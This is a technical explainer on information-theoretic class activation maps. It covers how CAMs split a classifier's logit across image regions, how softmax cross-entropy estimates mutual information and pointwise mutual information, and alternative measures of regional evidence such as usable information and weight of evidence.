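# Information-theoretic class activation maps: how much evidence an image region carries about a label

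## Background: image classifiers, class activation maps and information

A class activation map (CAM) is a heat map laid over a photograph to show which parts of it raise an image classifier's score for a particular label. If a classifier labels a picture of a seabird "albatross", for example, a user can check the map to see whether the score came from the bird or from the sea behind it. Researchers also use CAMs to find objects in images where nobody has marked the objects' positions. An information-theoretic class activation map attempts to measure how much evidence each region carries about the label in bits, the unit of information.

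The original method dates from 2015, and stronger networks have long since replaced the ones its inventors tested, but the maps are still in everyday use. In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe CAM and its variants as a dominant way of explaining vision models. They also point out that a map highlighting a bird's beak doesn't show whether the model relies on the beak's shape, colour or texture.

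### From an image to a probability

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation maps using several networks. One was a modified version of VGGnet, a 2014 convolutional network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it, and the network replaces negative results with zero. Each filter therefore produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to the previous layer's feature maps, and pooling layers in between shrink the grids. The last convolutional layer of the modified network produces 1,024 feature maps, each with 14 by 14 cells. The number in each cell measures how strongly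 one learned pattern is present around that location.

The network then discards the locations. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with the mean of its 196 values, which leaves 1,024 numbers for the whole image. A linear layer turns these into one score per class: it multiplies each number by a weight that belongs to that class and that feature, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. This score is the class's logit. Write $g_k(a,b)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at cell $(a,b)$, $w_k^y$ for the weight of feature $k$ for class $y$, $Z$ for the number of cells and $\beta_y$ for the bias. The logit of class $y$ for image $x$ is then

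$$n(x)_y = \sum_k w_k^y \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{a,b} g_k(a,b) \right) + \beta_y .$$

Logits can be any positive or negative numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(n(x)_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(n(x)_{y'})} .$$

Training adjusts the filters and weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For one image, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the softmax assigns to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if that probability is 1, about 0.69 if it is one half, and about 6.9 if it is one in a thousand. Zhou and colleagues trained on 1.3 million images from 1,000 classes. The labels gave only class names, so the training data contained no information about where objects were in the images.

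### The class activation map

Positions come back with one step of algebra. The logit is a sum over features of a sum over cells, and the order of two finite sums does not matter. Doing the sum over features first gives one number per cell,

$$M_y(a,b) = \sum_k w_k^y \, g_k(a,b),$$

and the logit becomes

$$n(x)_y = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{a,b} M_y(a,b) + \beta_y .$$

The grid of values $M_y(a,b)$ is the class activation map for class $y$. It splits the logit exactly into one contribution per cell, except for the pooling factor $1/Z$ and the bias. Zhou and colleagues leave out the pooling factor by writing the pooling step as a plain sum, which is harmless because the weights can absorb it. If the weights come straight from a network that averages over a 14 by 14 grid, however, a cell with the value 196 adds only 1 to the logit. The bias belongs to no cell. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero and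 report little or no effect on classification.

A toy network illustrates the arithmetic. It has a two-by-two grid, three classes, no biases and two features, which we can call "pointed ear" and "fur". For one image, the ear map holds 4 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and the fur map holds 2 and 4 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row. The ear and fur weights are 2 and 1 for cat, 0 and 1.5 for dog, and −1 and 0 for car. The class activation maps are as follows.

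| Class | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Mean (the logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.727 |
| Dog | 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.268 |
| Car | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.005 |

The cat map peaks at the ear. Its second-highest value is in the top right cell, which contains only fur. That cell adds more to the dog logit than to the cat logit, but a viewer can't tell this from the cat map alone.

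A single image has a different map for each class. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part. To lay the maps over the photograph, they enlarge each map to the size of the image, so that each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The enlarged map looks more precise than it is. After a dozen or so convolutional layers, a cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect its value, is much larger than the square the cell covers.

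The exact split also depends on the architecture. It works because only an average and a linear layer come between the last feature maps and the logits. The original VGGnet has several fully connected layers there, each followed by a non-linear step, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove them and retrain. The network's top guess was then wrong on 33.4% of validation images, up from 31.2%. For AlexNet, an older network, the error rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. Replacing the average with a maximum would also have broken the split, since a maximum passes on the value of only one cell per feature. Zhou and colleagues argue that training with an average also pushes a network to respond to all the distinctive parts of an object and not just one, because every low value reduces the mean.

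*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed the need for a special architecture. It replaces the weight $w_k^y$ with the gradient of the logit with respect to feature map $k$, averaged over the cells. This works on almost any convolutional network, including those that caption images or answer questions about them. On a network that already ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the original CAM up to a constant factor, with negative values set to zero.

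### Entropy, mutual information and pointwise mutual information

The theory of information begins from uncertainty. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a measure of how uncertain one is about an outcome when one knows only the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Shannon asked that the measure change smoothly with the probabilities, that it grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and that it come out the same whether one makes a choice in a single step or breaks it into successive steps, with each later step weighted by how often it arises. Only one formula meets these requirements, up to a constant that sets the unit. It is the entropy,

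$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y).$$

The base of the logarithm sets the unit of entropy: base 2 gives bits, and the natural logarithm gives what Shannon called natural units, now called nats. One nat is $1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$ bits (McAllester, 2023, *Some Information Theory*). Machine learning software mostly uses nats. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain. For $n$ possible outcomes, it reaches its maximum of $\log n$ when all are equally likely.

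Dive into Deep Learning's *Information Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a friend who draws a card from a shuffled deck and describes it. "I see a card" carries 0 bits. "I see a heart" carries 2 bits, because it singles out one of four equally likely suits, and naming the card exactly carries about 5.7 bits. The logarithm makes the information from independent facts add up. A card's rank is independent of its suit and carries $\log_2 13$, or about 3.7 bits, which added to the 2 bits for the suit gives 5.7. If the friend reported the suit and then the colour, the second report would add nothing, because the suit already determines the colour.

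Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the entropy of the label minus the entropy that remains, on average, once one knows the image:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Suppose that a label is equally likely to be cat, dog, car or bus. Its entropy is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. A cue reveals whether the object in the picture has fur, which rules out either car and bus or cat and dog. In both cases two equally likely labels remain, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information between cue and label is 1 bit. A perfect cue would provide 2 bits, the maximum possible, because it would remove all the uncertainty. Similarly, an image from a set with 1,000 equally common classes carries at most about 10 bits about its label, even if storing the image takes millions of bits.

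Mutual information is an average over all images, whereas a heat map concerns one image and one label. The quantity that fits this case is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the probability of the label once one has the image with its probability beforehand:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)} .$$

In the example, seeing fur raises the probability of cat from one quarter to one half, so the PMI is $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. The PMI is positive when the image makes the label more likely, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it makes the label less likely. The mutual information is the average PMI over all pairs of image and label, weighted by how often each pair occurs.

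Now suppose another cue changes the probabilities of the four labels from 0.25 each to 0.7 for cat and 0.1 each for dog, car and bus. The PMI is 1.49 bits for cat and −1.32 bits for each of the others. The average PMI, weighted by the new probabilities, is 0.64 bits, which equals the fall in entropy from 2 bits to 1.36 bits.

Shannon proved that knowing one variable never increases the uncertainty about another on average, so mutual information cannot be negative. A particular observation can still leave a person less sure. If 90% of the animals in an area are dogs and the rest are foxes, a blurred photograph that makes the two equally likely raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, even though the photograph's PMI with "fox" is 2.3 bits. Evidence for a label and certainty about it are therefore different quantities and need separate maps.

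Shannon also treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. A number of bits measures how far the probabilities moved, regardless of whether a beak or a patch of water moved them. Expressing a heat map in bits would therefore not remove the limit that Zhao and colleagues describe.

### From a heat map to an amount of evidence

Suppose that the toy network's three classes are equally common and that its softmax output gives the probability of each label given the image. The PMI of the image with cat is then $\log_2(0.727/0.333)$, or 1.13 bits. The cat map holds the values 10, 4, 1 and 1, but the derivation of the map gives no reason to read these as shares of the 1.13 bits. All four values in the dog map are positive, so every cell appears to support that label, but the PMI of the image with dog is −0.32 bits, which means that the image as a whole is slight evidence against it.

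A CAM value has no fixed zero. Subtracting 1 from the fur weight of all three classes in the toy network lowers every logit for a given image by the same amount. The softmax divides this change out, so the probabilities stay the same, a property called shift invariance. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is also the same for both versions of the network. But the cat map changes from 10, 4, 1, 1 to 8, 0, 0, 0. Three cells that seemed to support the label now appear to contribute nothing, even though the classifier behaves identically on every input.

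CAM values also have no unit, so in practice people read them relative to one another. For example, to draw a box around an object, Zhou and colleagues keep the cells whose value exceeds 20% of the map's maximum. Multiplying the whole map by a thousand would give the same box. Relative values are enough to find the part of an image with the highest values, but not to say that one region carries twice the evidence of another, or to compare regions across two images. This raises the question of whether a CAM value can be converted into an amount of evidence.

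In *Rethinking Softmax with Cross-Entropy* (2019), Zhenyue Qin, Dongwoo Kim and Tom Gedeon argued that a classifier trained in the ordinary way already estimates the mutual information between images and labels. They used this interpretation to define the informative class activation map, or infoCAM, which compares a region's support for one label with its support for the others. In 2021 they presented the two parts of this work separately at a workshop on explainable AI. *Neural Network Classifier as Mutual Information Evaluator* covers the estimator, and *Informative Class Activation Maps* covers the map, with the stated aim of showing how the information in parts of an image adds up to the information in the whole.

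## How a trained classifier estimates mutual information

Calculating the mutual information between images and labels requires the true probability $p(y \mid x)$, which nobody knows for photographs. Qin, Kim and Gedeon argue that a set of labelled images and a classifier whose output approximates that probability are enough to estimate the mutual information. Replacing the true probability with the classifier's output gives an average that can't exceed the true mutual information, and training the classifier raises the average towards it.

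### A lower bound from any set of predictions

Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability that some model assigns to label $y$ after seeing image $x$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm splits the mutual information into two averages over pairs of image and label:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right].$$

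The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and the model's, averaged over images. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. Dropping it therefore leaves a lower bound:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y)}\right] = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y \mid x)\right].$$

The right-hand side is the entropy of the labels minus the model's average cross-entropy loss. Barber and Agakov (2003) proposed this kind of bound for noisy communication channels in *The IM Algorithm*. In one of their applications, several mobile phones send bits to a base station at the same time. The entropy of the message is known, so they only need to measure how well the base station decodes it. The entropy of image labels is just as easy to get, by counting the labels. A bound that starts from the entropy of the images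 is much harder to use because that entropy is often unknown, as Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*.

In the earlier example with four equally likely labels, the true probabilities after seeing a cue were 0.7 for cat and 0.1 for each of the other labels, and the cue carried 0.64 bits on average. If a model instead assigns 0.9 to cat and 0.033 to each of the others, its average loss is 1.58 bits, so the bound is 2 − 1.58, or 0.42 bits. The 0.22-bit difference between the bound and the true value is the KL divergence.

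### From logits to mutual information

To get $q$ from a neural network, let the network produce an unconstrained score $f(x,y)$ for each image and label, and normalise as the softmax does, but with each label weighted by its frequency:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y)\exp f(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y') \exp f(x,y')} .$$

Substituting this into the bound cancels $p(y)$ and gives

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x,y) - \log \sum_{y'} p(y') \exp f(x,y') \right].$$

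The two sides are equal when $f(x,y)$ is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus any function $c(x)$ of the image alone. $c(x)$ appears in both terms on the right and cancels. The values of a class activation map have no fixed zero because of this same shift invariance.

A classifier's logits are scores of exactly this kind, so we can set $f(x,y) = n(x)_y$. If there are $M$ labels and all are equally frequent, $p(y')$ is $1/M$ throughout, and the bound becomes $\log M$ minus the ordinary cross-entropy loss with softmax. The highest value of the bound over all possible functions is the mutual information itself. Hence

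$$I(X;Y) = \log M - \min_n \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{\exp(n(x)_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(n(x)_{y'})}\right].$$

This is the first theorem of Qin and colleagues. A classifier that assigns $1/M$ to every label has a loss of $\log M$, which gives an estimate of zero, and a classifier with zero loss gives an estimate of $\log M$, the full entropy of the labels. A ten-class network with a loss of 0.3 nats on new images gives an estimate of 2.30 − 0.30 = 2.0 nats, or 2.9 bits.

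Leaving out the average gives a formula for one image and one label:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = n(x)_y - \log \sum_{y'} \exp(n(x)_{y'}) + \log M .$$

For the toy network's logits of 4, 3 and −1, the log-sum-exp term is 4.32 and $\log 3$ is 1.10. The PMI is therefore 0.78 nats for cat and −0.22 nats for dog, which matches the values in bits found earlier. Adding the same number to every logit also leaves the PMI unchanged, so for the image as a whole the formula has the unit and the zero that the map lacked.

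All of this is algebra except for the premise that a real network gets close to the lowest attainable loss. Qin and colleagues prove this only in the limit. Their proof combines the universal approximation theorem (a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired) with a law of large numbers (averages over enough samples come close to the true averages). The proof doesn't show how many images or how large a network one needs, and it assumes that training finds the best weights.

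The link between this loss and mutual information was known before Qin and colleagues' work. Bridle (1989), in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, an early paper on softmax, showed that training a network with softmax and this loss is equivalent to maximum mutual information training, which speech researchers already used. Bridle's reasoning is broadly the same as theirs. If the label frequencies are fixed, maximising the mutual information means maximising the log probability of the correct labels. Qin and colleagues cite the speech work and write that it does not show the relationship with softmax, but Bridle's paper largely does. They add the use of a trained network to measure mutual information, a correction for unequal label frequencies, and a map of where the evidence lies.

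### Labels with unequal frequencies

When some labels are commoner than others, the frequencies $p(y')$ have to stay in the formula. Qin and colleagues build them into the output layer and call the result the probability-corrected softmax, or PC-softmax:

$$\sigma_p(n(x))_y = \frac{\exp(n(x)_y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y') \exp(n(x)_{y'})} .$$

They take $p(y')$ from the label counts in the training set. Their second theorem shows that the lowest attainable loss with this output gives the negative of the mutual information, and that the estimate converges to the true value as the dataset grows.

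At the optimum, the corrected softmax outputs $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$, which is not a probability and can be far above one for a rare label. Multiplying this ratio by the label's frequency gives the label's probability. The class with the highest output therefore has the highest PMI, but it is not necessarily the most probable class. Suppose again that 90% of the animals in an area are dogs and 10% are foxes, and that a photograph has a 70% chance of showing a dog and a 30% chance of showing a fox. The output is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, for dog and 0.3/0.1, or 3, for fox. Someone who picks the highest output will answer "fox" and be wrong 70% of the time. The photograph is still evidence for a fox, because it raises the probability of a fox from 10% to 30%.

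Choosing the highest ratio makes sense if mistakes on rare classes matter as much as mistakes on common ones. To test this, Qin and colleagues discarded nine tenths of the images of even digits from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and half of the images for half of the species from CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Accuracy averaged over classes rose from 95.05% to 96.30% on the digits and from 84.63% to 87.69% on the birds. Overall accuracy rose much less, from 96.81% to 96.86% and from 89.21% to 89.73%. On balanced versions of the two datasets, the corrected and plain softmax differed by at most 0.05 percentage points.

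Other researchers arrived at nearly the same correction while trying to handle rare classes, not to measure information. Two of their papers appeared in July 2020, between the first (November 2019) and last (September 2020) versions of Qin and colleagues' preprint. In *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) multiply each exponentiated logit by the number of training images in its class. The resulting loss differs from the PC-softmax loss only by a constant for each label, so the gradients are identical. They also warn that using their softmax while sampling all classes equally often during training corrects twice, which gives a class with $n$ images a weight close to $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$.

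*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (2020) presents two options: changing the loss in this way, or training as usual and then subtracting the log frequency of each class from its logit. It traces the idea back to work from 2000. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022), an entry to a snake identification contest, used a dataset with 6,472 images of the most common species and 5 of the rarest. At full strength, the adjustment raises the rarest species' logit by 7.2 nats relative to that of the most common.

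Because the adjustment can be made afterwards, the PC-softmax is also not strictly necessary for measuring information. An ordinary classifier can absorb the log frequencies into its biases, one number per class, so the two kinds of network can represent the same predictions. If the softmax is ordinary and the labels are not equally frequent, $\log M$ is replaced by $-\log p(y)$ when adding to the log probability to calculate a PMI, and by the label entropy $H(Y)$ when calculating the average.

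### A test with five Gaussian classes

Since the true mutual information between photographs and labels is unknown, Qin and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial data. They drew points from five overlapping Gaussians with unit variance in every direction and labeled each point by the Gaussian it came from. The means were at 0, 2, −2, 4 and −4, in spaces of 1, 2, 5 and 10 dimensions. They used a four-layer network to predict the label.

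For reference values, they used the Monte Carlo method, which averages the true log ratio over many sampled points and was possible only because they knew the distributions. They also ran MINE (mutual information neural estimation), a 2018 method that trains a network to score pairs of input and label. MINE subtracts the log of an average of exponentiated scores over randomly re-paired inputs and labels. McAllester and Stratos (2018) explain in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that very rare pairs can dominate such an average and be missing from the sample. Poole and colleagues note that MINE's estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. A classifier avoids this sampling problem because it sums over all the labels for each input.

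With 12,000 points per class, the results in nats were as follows. The last column is the best accuracy any classifier could reach, calculated from the distances between the means.

| Dimensions | Monte Carlo | MINE | Softmax | Network's accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 74% | 75% |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 85% | 87% |
| 5 | 1.54 | 1.46 | 1.48 | 94% | 98% |
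| 10 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 98% | 99.9% |

The softmax estimates are within 0.06 nats of the reference values and always below them, as expected of a lower bound. The accuracies suggest that the gap exists because the networks did not learn to separate the classes as well as possible in 5 and 10 dimensions, where the classes are almost perfectly separable.

In the unbalanced test, the classes had 6,000, 12,000, 18,000, 24,000 and 30,000 points. The last column in this table is a recalculation, explained below.

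| Dimensions | Monte Carlo | MINE | Plain softmax | PC-softmax | Plain softmax, less 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.24 |

At face value, the results for the correction are mixed: the PC-softmax is closer to the reference than the plain softmax in 1 and 2 dimensions but further away in 5 and 10. However, the plain softmax overshoots the reference by 0.08 or 0.09 nats in 1 and 2 dimensions, which a lower bound should not do beyond sampling error. This is probably because the formula for balanced labels adds $\log 5$, or 1.609 nats, whereas the entropy of these unequal labels is only 1.490 nats. If Qin and colleagues added $\log 5$ here too, every plain softmax estimate is 0.12 nats too high.

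Subtracting 0.12 brings all four values below the reference. The plain softmax then does slightly better than the PC-softmax in 1 dimension, slightly worse in 2 and 5, and clearly worse in 10. On this reading, the plain softmax's apparent advantage in higher dimensions comes from adding too large a constant to an estimate that is too low. Either way, the PC-softmax falls short of the reference by 0.13 to 0.14 nats in 5 and 10 dimensions, even though the data are far simpler than photographs.

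### What can go wrong with the estimate

The bound holds for the loss on the population of images, but the loss on the training images can be much lower. A network that has memorised randomly labelled images has a training loss near zero, so the formula would give an estimate near $\log M$ even though the true mutual information is zero. The loss therefore has to be measured on images the network did not train on.

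Even then, a good average does not make the individual PMIs reliable. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that it is right on 70% of the images to which it assigns a probability of 0.7. An overconfident classifier is right less often than its probabilities imply. The model in the four-label example assigned 0.9 to cat when the true probability was 0.7. Its PMI is therefore 1.85 bits for cat instead of 1.49, and −2.91 bits for each other label instead of −1.32. Its average PMI over the true labels is 0.42 bits, below the true average of 0.64, but weighting the PMIs by the model's own probabilities gives 1.37 bits, more than twice the true average.

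Correcting for label frequencies does not fix errors in the network's probabilities. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that adjusted logits give $p(y \mid x)/p(y)$ only if the original network models the training probabilities exactly, which is not achievable in practice. Perfect calibration is a weaker condition but still necessary.

Another difficulty is that the PMI can't exceed $\log M$ when the $M$ labels are equally frequent, and it comes close to this limit whenever the classifier is confident. With 1,000 classes, a probability of 0.99 gives a PMI of 6.90 nats and a probability of 0.9999 gives 6.91, so most images that a strong classifier recognises will have almost the same PMI with their label. The difference between two labels' PMIs has no such limit. If one other label has all the remaining probability, the difference is 4.6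 nats in the first case and 9.2 in the second. For equally frequent labels, this equals the difference between the two logits, which is one reason to build region scores from differences.

McAllester and Stratos raise a more general objection. Suppose a method takes $N$ samples and returns a number that is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time, whatever the population. They prove that when $N \geq 50$, this number is almost always at most $2 \ln N + 5$ nats, because a sample can't reliably distinguish a very large population from one with some multiple of $N^2$ members. The entropy of the smaller population is about $2 \ln N$ plus a constant, and the mutual information can't exceed the entropy. To avoid overestimating the mutual information of the smaller population, the method therefore has to return a low number for both.

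This limit matters a great deal for pairs of complex things such as related news articles, which McAllester and Stratos estimate share more than 120 bits (about 83 nats). It matters much less for labels, because an image can carry at most 6.9 nats about which of 1,000 classes it belongs to, well below the limit of about 33 nats for 1.3 million training images.

The method McAllester and Stratos recommend is also close to what a classifier does. They estimate two entropies by training models with cross-entropy loss, then subtract one from the other. On artificial data with a true mutual information of 106.3 nats, this method gave 104.2, while a carefully tuned MINE gave 34.6. In general, the difference between the two estimates is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both contain errors. When one variable is a class label, its entropy can be estimated by counting labels, so the result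 is again a lower bound, apart from sampling error.

That sampling error is small. By a standard result they quote, if the loss on any one image is at most 10 nats, 50,000 held-out images give the average loss to within about 0.06 nats with 95% confidence. But testing on more images does not measure how much lower a better model's loss would be. McAllester and Stratos concede that nobody can rule out future models that predict far better than current ones. The gap between the bound and the true mutual information of photographs and labels therefore remains unknown.

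### Usable information

One reply is to change the definition of what the classifier measures. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory it carries as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For a reader who can't decrypt it, it is useless. They therefore define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of models that the reader is able to use:

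$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

The first term is the lowest loss a model in the family can reach with no input (written $\varnothing$). The second is the lowest loss it can reach with the input. The family must allow a model to ignore its input, so the difference is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

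Processing an image can increase its usable information about the label, because a simple model may be able to read the label from a network's feature maps when it could not do so from the pixels. Processing can never increase Shannon mutual information with the label, so by that measure the feature maps are at best as informative as the pixels. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that features that encode a label in a highly nonlinear form may have high mutual information with it but little usable information.

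For a classifier with balanced labels, the first term is $\log M$ and the second is the lowest loss that the architecture can reach. Their difference is the estimate of Qin and colleagues, but here it is the quantity itself rather than a lower bound on a larger one. Xu and colleagues also prove that one can estimate it from a finite sample, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ and is larger for more flexible families. However, the value depends on the architecture as well as the images, although this is arguably an advantage for someone who wants to explain a classifier.

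Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the definition to single examples. They train one model with the inputs and another with empty inputs. The pointwise $\mathcal{V}$-information (PVI) of a held-out example is the difference between the log probabilities that the two models assign to its correct label. With $M$ equally frequent labels, the model without inputs learns to assign $1/M$ to each, and the PVI is then given by the PMI formula above. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the same definitions and says their main strength is that they allow many kinds of comparison on one scale, in bits.

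Ethayarajh and colleagues studied how such scores behave, using language models that are now old. On three datasets, the examples that the model BERT classified correctly had an average PVI 2.5 to 3.0 bits higher than those it got wrong. Some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabelled. Scores from different models agreed closely on a large dataset of sentence pairs (correlations above 0.8) but only moderately on a dataset of grammatical judgements (0.40 to 0.65), so a single score can depend heavily on which model produced it.

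They also found that overtraining damages the estimate before accuracy. After ten rounds of training on the sentence pairs, usable information on held-out examples was at its lowest for all four models, while accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had become less certain of the correct labels but were not yet choosing wrong ones. Usable information is defined by the best model in a family, which an overtrained or badly calibrated network is not. The new definition removes the objection that the average is only a bound, but it does not correct an overconfident network's scores for single images.

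Ethayarajh and colleagues also measured the information in part of an input by keeping only that part and training a new model on it. In a dataset for detecting hate speech, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information BERT could use to predict the label. A heat map, by contrast, has to assign information to parts of an image using a network trained on whole images.

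## What it can mean for a region to carry information about a label

Training a model on only part of an input measures what that part reveals about the label by itself. Heat map values may instead reflect what a region adds to its surroundings, or just which pixels a particular network uses. People call all three the information in a region, but one can be at its maximum while another is zero.

We can compare them using an imaginary set of bird photographs. Half show waterbirds and half show landbirds, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. The background is water or land, and it matches the bird in 90% of the photographs of each kind. The bird itself always determines the label. We write $x_R$ for the pixels in region $R$ of one image and $x_{\bar R}$ for all its other pixels. Capitals such as $X_R$ denote the corresponding random variables across the dataset.

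### A region by itself

With one region in place of the whole image, the mutual information with the label is

$$I(X_R;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_R).$$

Mutual information measures how much someone who sees only this region learns about the label, on average over the whole dataset. Seeing the background lowers the entropy of the label from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the background carries 0.53 bits. The bird carries 1 bit. The average requires a region that exists in every photograph. "The background" qualifies if someone has outlined all the birds, but "the bird's left foot" doesn't if some of the birds are swimming and their feet are hidden.

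For a single image, the question is how much more likely the region, seen by itself, makes the label. The region's PMI gives the answer:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x_R,y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x_R)}{p(y)} .$$

For a waterbird on water, the PMI of the background with "waterbird" is $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.85 bits. For a waterbird on land it is $\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or −2.32 bits, so the background is evidence against the correct label. One photograph in ten has a mismatched background like this, so the average PMI is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits. This average is the mutual information, and it can't be negative, roughly because a region can count heavily against the correct label only if it shows something rare for that label, and rare cases have little weight in the average.

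### What a region adds to the rest of the image

Someone who has already seen the rest of the image may learn much less from a region, or much more. The conditional mutual information measures how much the region adds on average:

$$I(X_R;Y \mid X_{\bar R}) = H(Y \mid X_{\bar R}) - H(Y \mid X).$$

The background adds no information about the label once the bird is known, but the bird adds 0.47 bits to what the background provides, which removes all the remaining uncertainty. For one image and one label, the corresponding quantity is $\log\, p(y \mid x)/p(y \mid x_{\bar R})$. The bird adds 0.15 bits if it is a waterbird on water, but 3.32 bits if it is a waterbird on land, where the background suggests the wrong label.

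Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, drew maps of this pointwise quantity, using a classifier's probabilities in place of the true ones. In one example, a version of VGGnet mistook a parachute for a balloon. The orange fabric counted in favour of "balloon" and the ropes counted against it. Yi and colleagues also averaged the values over all labels, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. The resulting map is never negative and shows how far each region moves the predictions, whichever label it favours.

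The information a region carries about a label depends heavily on the region's size. A pixel's neighbours nearly determine its colour, so a single pixel adds almost no information about the label, even in the middle of the object. Yi and colleagues explain that a region gets a high value only if it is both relevant to the label and hard to predict from its surroundings. They therefore scored patches of 8 by 8 pixels.

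*MCIR* (2026) still advocates measuring added information, which is what a feature contributes beyond a selected group of related features. It scales the result to lie between 0 and 1, and a feature that exactly repeats what the group provides gets zero. The result depends on which features are in the group. Added information is also much harder to estimate than the information in a feature by itself, according to *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for measuring feature importance.

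### One class against another

The weight of evidence measures how much more likely an image of class $y$ is to contain the region than an image of class $y'$.

$$W(y/y' : x_R) = \log \frac{p(x_R \mid y)}{p(x_R \mid y')} .$$

Alan Turing used this quantity to break codes during the Second World War, as Turing's statistical assistant, I. J. Good (1979), recounts in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already called it the weight of evidence in 1878. It looks as if one would need the probability of a particular arrangement of pixels, which nobody can calculate. But by Bayes' theorem, $p(x_R \mid y)$ equals $p(x_R)\,p(y \mid x_R)/p(y)$, and $p(x_R)$ cancels when we divide. What remains is a difference of two PMIs:

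$$W(y/y' : x_R) = \mathrm{PMI}(x_R,y) - \mathrm{PMI}(x_R,y').$$

A water background has a PMI of 0.85 bits with "waterbird" and −2.32 bits with "landbird", so its weight of evidence for a waterbird over a landbird is 3.17 bits. This is $\log_2 9$, and the background changes the odds from 1:1 to 9:1. In general, the weight of evidence is the amount that the evidence adds to the log odds.

Turing measured weights of evidence in bans, which use base-10 logarithms, and in decibans, which are tenths of a ban. I. J. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change that people can perceive intuitively. The water background provides 9.5 decibans. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), a cough doubles the odds that a patient has flu, so its weight is 0.30 bans, which equals 3 decibans or 1 bit.

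Good's survey *Weight of Evidence* argues that the PMI is the wrong measure of support for a hypothesis. Evidence that raises a label's probability from one quarter to one half has a PMI of 1 bit with the label, and so does evidence that raises it from one half to certainty, which amounts to proof. The weight of evidence for the label over its negation is 1.58 bits in the first case and infinite in the second. The PMI also depends on how common the label is. If waterbirds made up 90% of the photographs, with everything else unchanged, the PMI of a water background with "waterbird" would drop from 0.85 bits to 0.13 bits, while the weight of evidence would stay at 3.17 bits.

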